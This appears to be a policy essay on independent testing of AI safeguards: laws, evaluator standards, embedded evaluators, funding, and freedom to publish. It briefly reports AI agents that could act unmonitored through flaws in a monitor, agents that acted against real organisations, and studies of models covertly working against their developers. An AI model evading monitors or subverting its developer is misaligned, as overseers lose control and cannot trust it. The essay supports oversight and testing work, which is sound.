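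An auditor checks what the developer claims about a test, for instance that the red team attacked the same configuration that customers use and that the report includes every failure. This takes less skill at breaking models but more access to records. Without a regulator to enforce its findings, an auditor can report a failure but can't make anyone act on it. Deb Raji, a researcher at Berkeley and Mozilla who has worked as an auditor, told the workshop that auditors lack standard procedures and protection from retaliation, and that audited companies face little accountability. She suggested studying the US Food and Drug Administration.

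### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest rules. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks they find. The companies may do the testing themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it.

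The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to safety measures that are robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, so the Code covers safeguards as well as capabilities and procedures. They also commit to using qualified, independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the company must take the added uncertainty into account.

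The exception for failed searches could matter a good deal, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, as Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR. Few of them can attack a well-defended system. Who counts as qualified and independent also matters, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on that question.

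The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. AISI and CAISI have neither the right to test nor the power to require a fix. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a numerical pass mark for safeguards, such as a minimum number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

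Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish, among other things, their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and how well the measures against those risks work. The law requires only disclosure on this point, so developers don't have to let outsiders attack their safeguards.

Two other California bills concern the people who do the checking. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, so its effect on safeguards would depend on the standards those bodies adopted. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not set standards for how well safeguards must work. Bills change between drafts, so anyone relying on these two, or on Illinois's SB 315, should check whether the current text requires attacks on the safeguards.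 Auditing whether a company followed its own plan is not enough, because the plan may not include such attacks.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Those practices can include safeguards against misuse, but a company could satisfy the wording with a review of documents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

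| Rule | Force | Capabilities and procedures | Safeguards | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Covered | Covered in general terms, through adversarial testing and risk reduction | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Covered | Covered, including robustness to jailbreaks | Expected, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure of how the company uses them |
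| California SB 813, 2025 version | Proposal | Left to certifying bodies | Left to certifying bodies | Certifying bodies |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Proposal | Auditors' conduct only | Not covered | Register of auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Covered | Covered only as part of "safety practices" | Pledged, with no rules on method |

Authorities can also sue after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California did so in November 2026, when its attorney general called OpenAI's Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may make a company more careful, but it can't replace testing before release.

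### The evaluators' own standard

With so few legal rules, evaluators have written their own. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist on which evaluators disclose how far they met them. The conditions apply to tests of both capabilities and safeguards. They cover matters such as access, time and conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still attack a safeguard badly.

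SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, shows how an evaluator can apply it. It asks for a version of the model with safeguards, as close as possible to the one customers will get, and one without them. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see its public reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no right to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

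SecureBio also goes beyond the standard. It keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a developer has trained on the test. For its other private tests, it withholds the answers from developers and gives them only summary scores. When publication is appropriate, it releases its own report alongside the company's.

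Despite these principles, SecureBio did not get enough time with GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

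A short testing window is especially misleading for safeguards, because finding nothing counts as a good result. Suppose an expert needs 80 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in every hour. At eight hours a day, the expert has a 33% chance of finding one in four days and an 86% chance in 20 days, so the same system would usually pass the short test and fail the long one.

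Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but it doesn't specifically ask about a job they recently left, a recent consulting contract or a job offer. The question needs changing because an accurate answer can leave out a conflict of interest. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

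Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar its competitors from doing so. AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in 2025 and OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, or whether it still holds the shares.

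Other fields have simple remedies for conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. American heart specialists let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain how a classifier works but have someone else grade the attacks.

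Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would be harder. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies in their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It now has a policy for weighing the skills it needs against possible bias. Such a policy is reasonable in a small field, provided that the evaluator discloses recent and prospective ties and keeps the people who have them out of the final judgement.

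### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. Such access could reveal problems that short external tests can't. For example, an evaluator who can read the incident logs and talk to engineers may learn that the company switched off a classifier for some customers, which they couldn't discover by prompting the public app.

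More than 100 researchers and practitioners, and later more than 200, signed an open letter on how this should work. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they set five conditions:

- The evaluators are independent of the company, control their own reports and have no other significant business with it.
- The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
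- Evaluators can publish their methods and findings and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can't punish them for unwelcome findings, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already conflicts with the condition on other business. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose revenue if its evaluators damage the relationship. NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that evaluators are useful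 only if people can trust what they report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
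| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. The assessors have short contracts, can't read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain staff. None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI's case is that this is a first phase, that the field has no settled norms, and that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

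OpenAI describes the first assessments under the agreements as covering alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They may show whether a model could evade its own developer's controls, but none of the four tasks measures how long an outsider needs to get weapons help from ChatGPT. For that, readers still depend on OpenAI's own tests and on outside testers such as AISI.

An earlier pilot shows both the value and the weakness of testing from inside. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring of internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched all the flaws that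 affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A contract for such testing should include a return visit to test the repairs.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such work around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. Apollo wrote it to address the risk that models covertly subvert their developers, but the approach would also suit misuse, where a claim as specific as the earlier one about a hospital attack would give evaluators something definite to disprove.

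### Who pays the testers

The argument for letting developers pay is that testing needs expert staff and computing power, and the companies that create the risk have the money. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover its costs, turns down funding in other cases and discloses which it has done. It never accepts money that depends on the results. The open letter has the same rule, so its signatories don't object to payment itself.

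Critics answer that a tester can favour a customer even when no explicit condition requires it. A firm that hopes for another contract may describe a serious jailbreak as moderate or stop searching a day early. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

Refusing payment from AI companies only partly removes an evaluator's conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from them, but it gets early access to their models and free use of their products, and it has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. Charitable funding can also create conflicts. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

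Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No tester would then depend on a single customer. But the Forum is an industry body, and companies that jointly controlled the fund could still favour lenient testers. An independent board could choose the testers and guarantee their funding for several years, whatever they found, but a developer could still refuse them access.

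### What testers may publish

Developers and evaluators agree that details useful to attackers should stay secret. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

The dispute is about who decides what evaluators publish. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only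 to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

In the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

Apollo's terms for its new assessment are better. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

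Testers can also come under pressure when a developer has no formal veto over their report. For their report on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they included and left out.

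Employees may also withhold information from outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs will be less willing to tell an evaluator where a safeguard is weak.

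Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. For a safeguard test, evaluators could publish the test conditions, the results and a list of unfixed flaws, and keep only the prompts and dangerous answers private. Time-limited redactions, which the open letter recommends, would let the public learn more once a flaw can no longer be exploited.

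### Attacking without permission

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can test only the public product, and the terms of service may forbid that. In 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbor", or legal and technical protection for people who test models in good faith. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* summarises their complaint that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited such research, and that the companies could suspend a researcher's account or sue. They also complained that only a small group of researchers whom the companies had chosen had legal permission.

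Even the threat of suspension can deter academics from testing safeguards, because they may need the same account for the rest of their work. Suspension also distorts published research, where a safeguard may look strong partly because the people who came close to breaking it lost their accounts.

Companies have a serious reason for these terms: to deter malicious users. Someone who asks fifty times for help with a nerve agent may be a researcher or an attacker, and the monitoring system can't distinguish the two from their requests. If users could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, attackers would make that claim too.

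The EU Code is meant to protect researchers without giving attackers that excuse. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To be protected, evaluators must not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger public safety. They must also follow the company's published disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

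Such protection would be easier to apply if researchers registered in advance. A researcher could give the company their name, account and test period, and the company would review alerts from that account before suspending it. The researcher should also agree not to keep or share dangerous answers. But a company's promise covers only its own actions, so a tester who breaks the law could still be prosecuted.

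### Relying on a few government teams

There are good reasons to leave the hardest attacks to a few government teams. Few people have the skills, and each additional team that learns how to break a biological safeguard is another possible source of leaks. A team that tests several companies can also compare their systems and recognise when two share a weakness.

A small number of teams is easy to overload or shut out. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in its own evaluation acted against real organisations in July 2026, and Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. A new government could also cut a team's budget or change its priorities. And if all companies rely on the same testers, they will all be exposed to any weaknesses those testers miss.

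Spreading the knowledge would reduce this dependence. AISI has published some of its evaluation software and works with institutes in other countries, including Germany and Australia. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results are relevant to a decision. A government team could follow this advice by leaving routine jailbreak tests to companies and non-profits and spending its time on safeguards whose failure would stop a release.

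The industry wants to keep outside testing flexible. The Frontier Model Forum supports it "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. This flexibility is reasonable because not every model needs weeks of expert attack, but it leaves the developer to judge when testing is appropriate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

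### Who should do what

To test the claim about a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, a regulator advised by cybersecurity specialists could set the 80 hours and the limit of 16 answers. The developer's red team would attack first and fix the weaknesses it found. AISI or a specialist firm would then attack the finished product with full information about the safeguards, while another group attacked it with only the information a customer has. An auditor who had taken no part in this work would regrade a sample of the answers and check that customers get the version the testers attacked.

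Where no regulator has the power to set requirements, the developer can publish its own before the test and let outsiders object. In most countries, the developer will also decide for now whether to release the model. Where it does, testers should report directly to its board, so that the managers responsible for the launch can't soften the findings first.

| Task | Who should lead | Who should support or check | Who should not do it alone |
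|---|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Regulator, or the developer where no regulator has the power | Government institutes and specialists in the relevant harm | Developer, because it could choose a mark it is sure to pass |
| Attacking before release | Developer's red team first, then a government institute, specialist non-profit or commercial firm | A second outside team with only a customer's access | Any single team, because it will have blind spots |
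| Attacking after release | Developer, through continuous testing and a public bounty | Independent researchers with legal protection | Bounty participants, because many capable attackers stay away |
| Checking results | Auditor or evaluator that took no part in the attacks | Specialists who regrade a sample of answers | The team that ran the test |
| Deciding on release | Developer's leadership, within limits set by a regulator | Board that hears from the testers directly | Testers, because they don't answer for the consequences |
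| Requiring a fix | Regulator with power to restrict or withdraw the model | Testers who repeat the attack after the repair | Developer, because a fix may delay its product |
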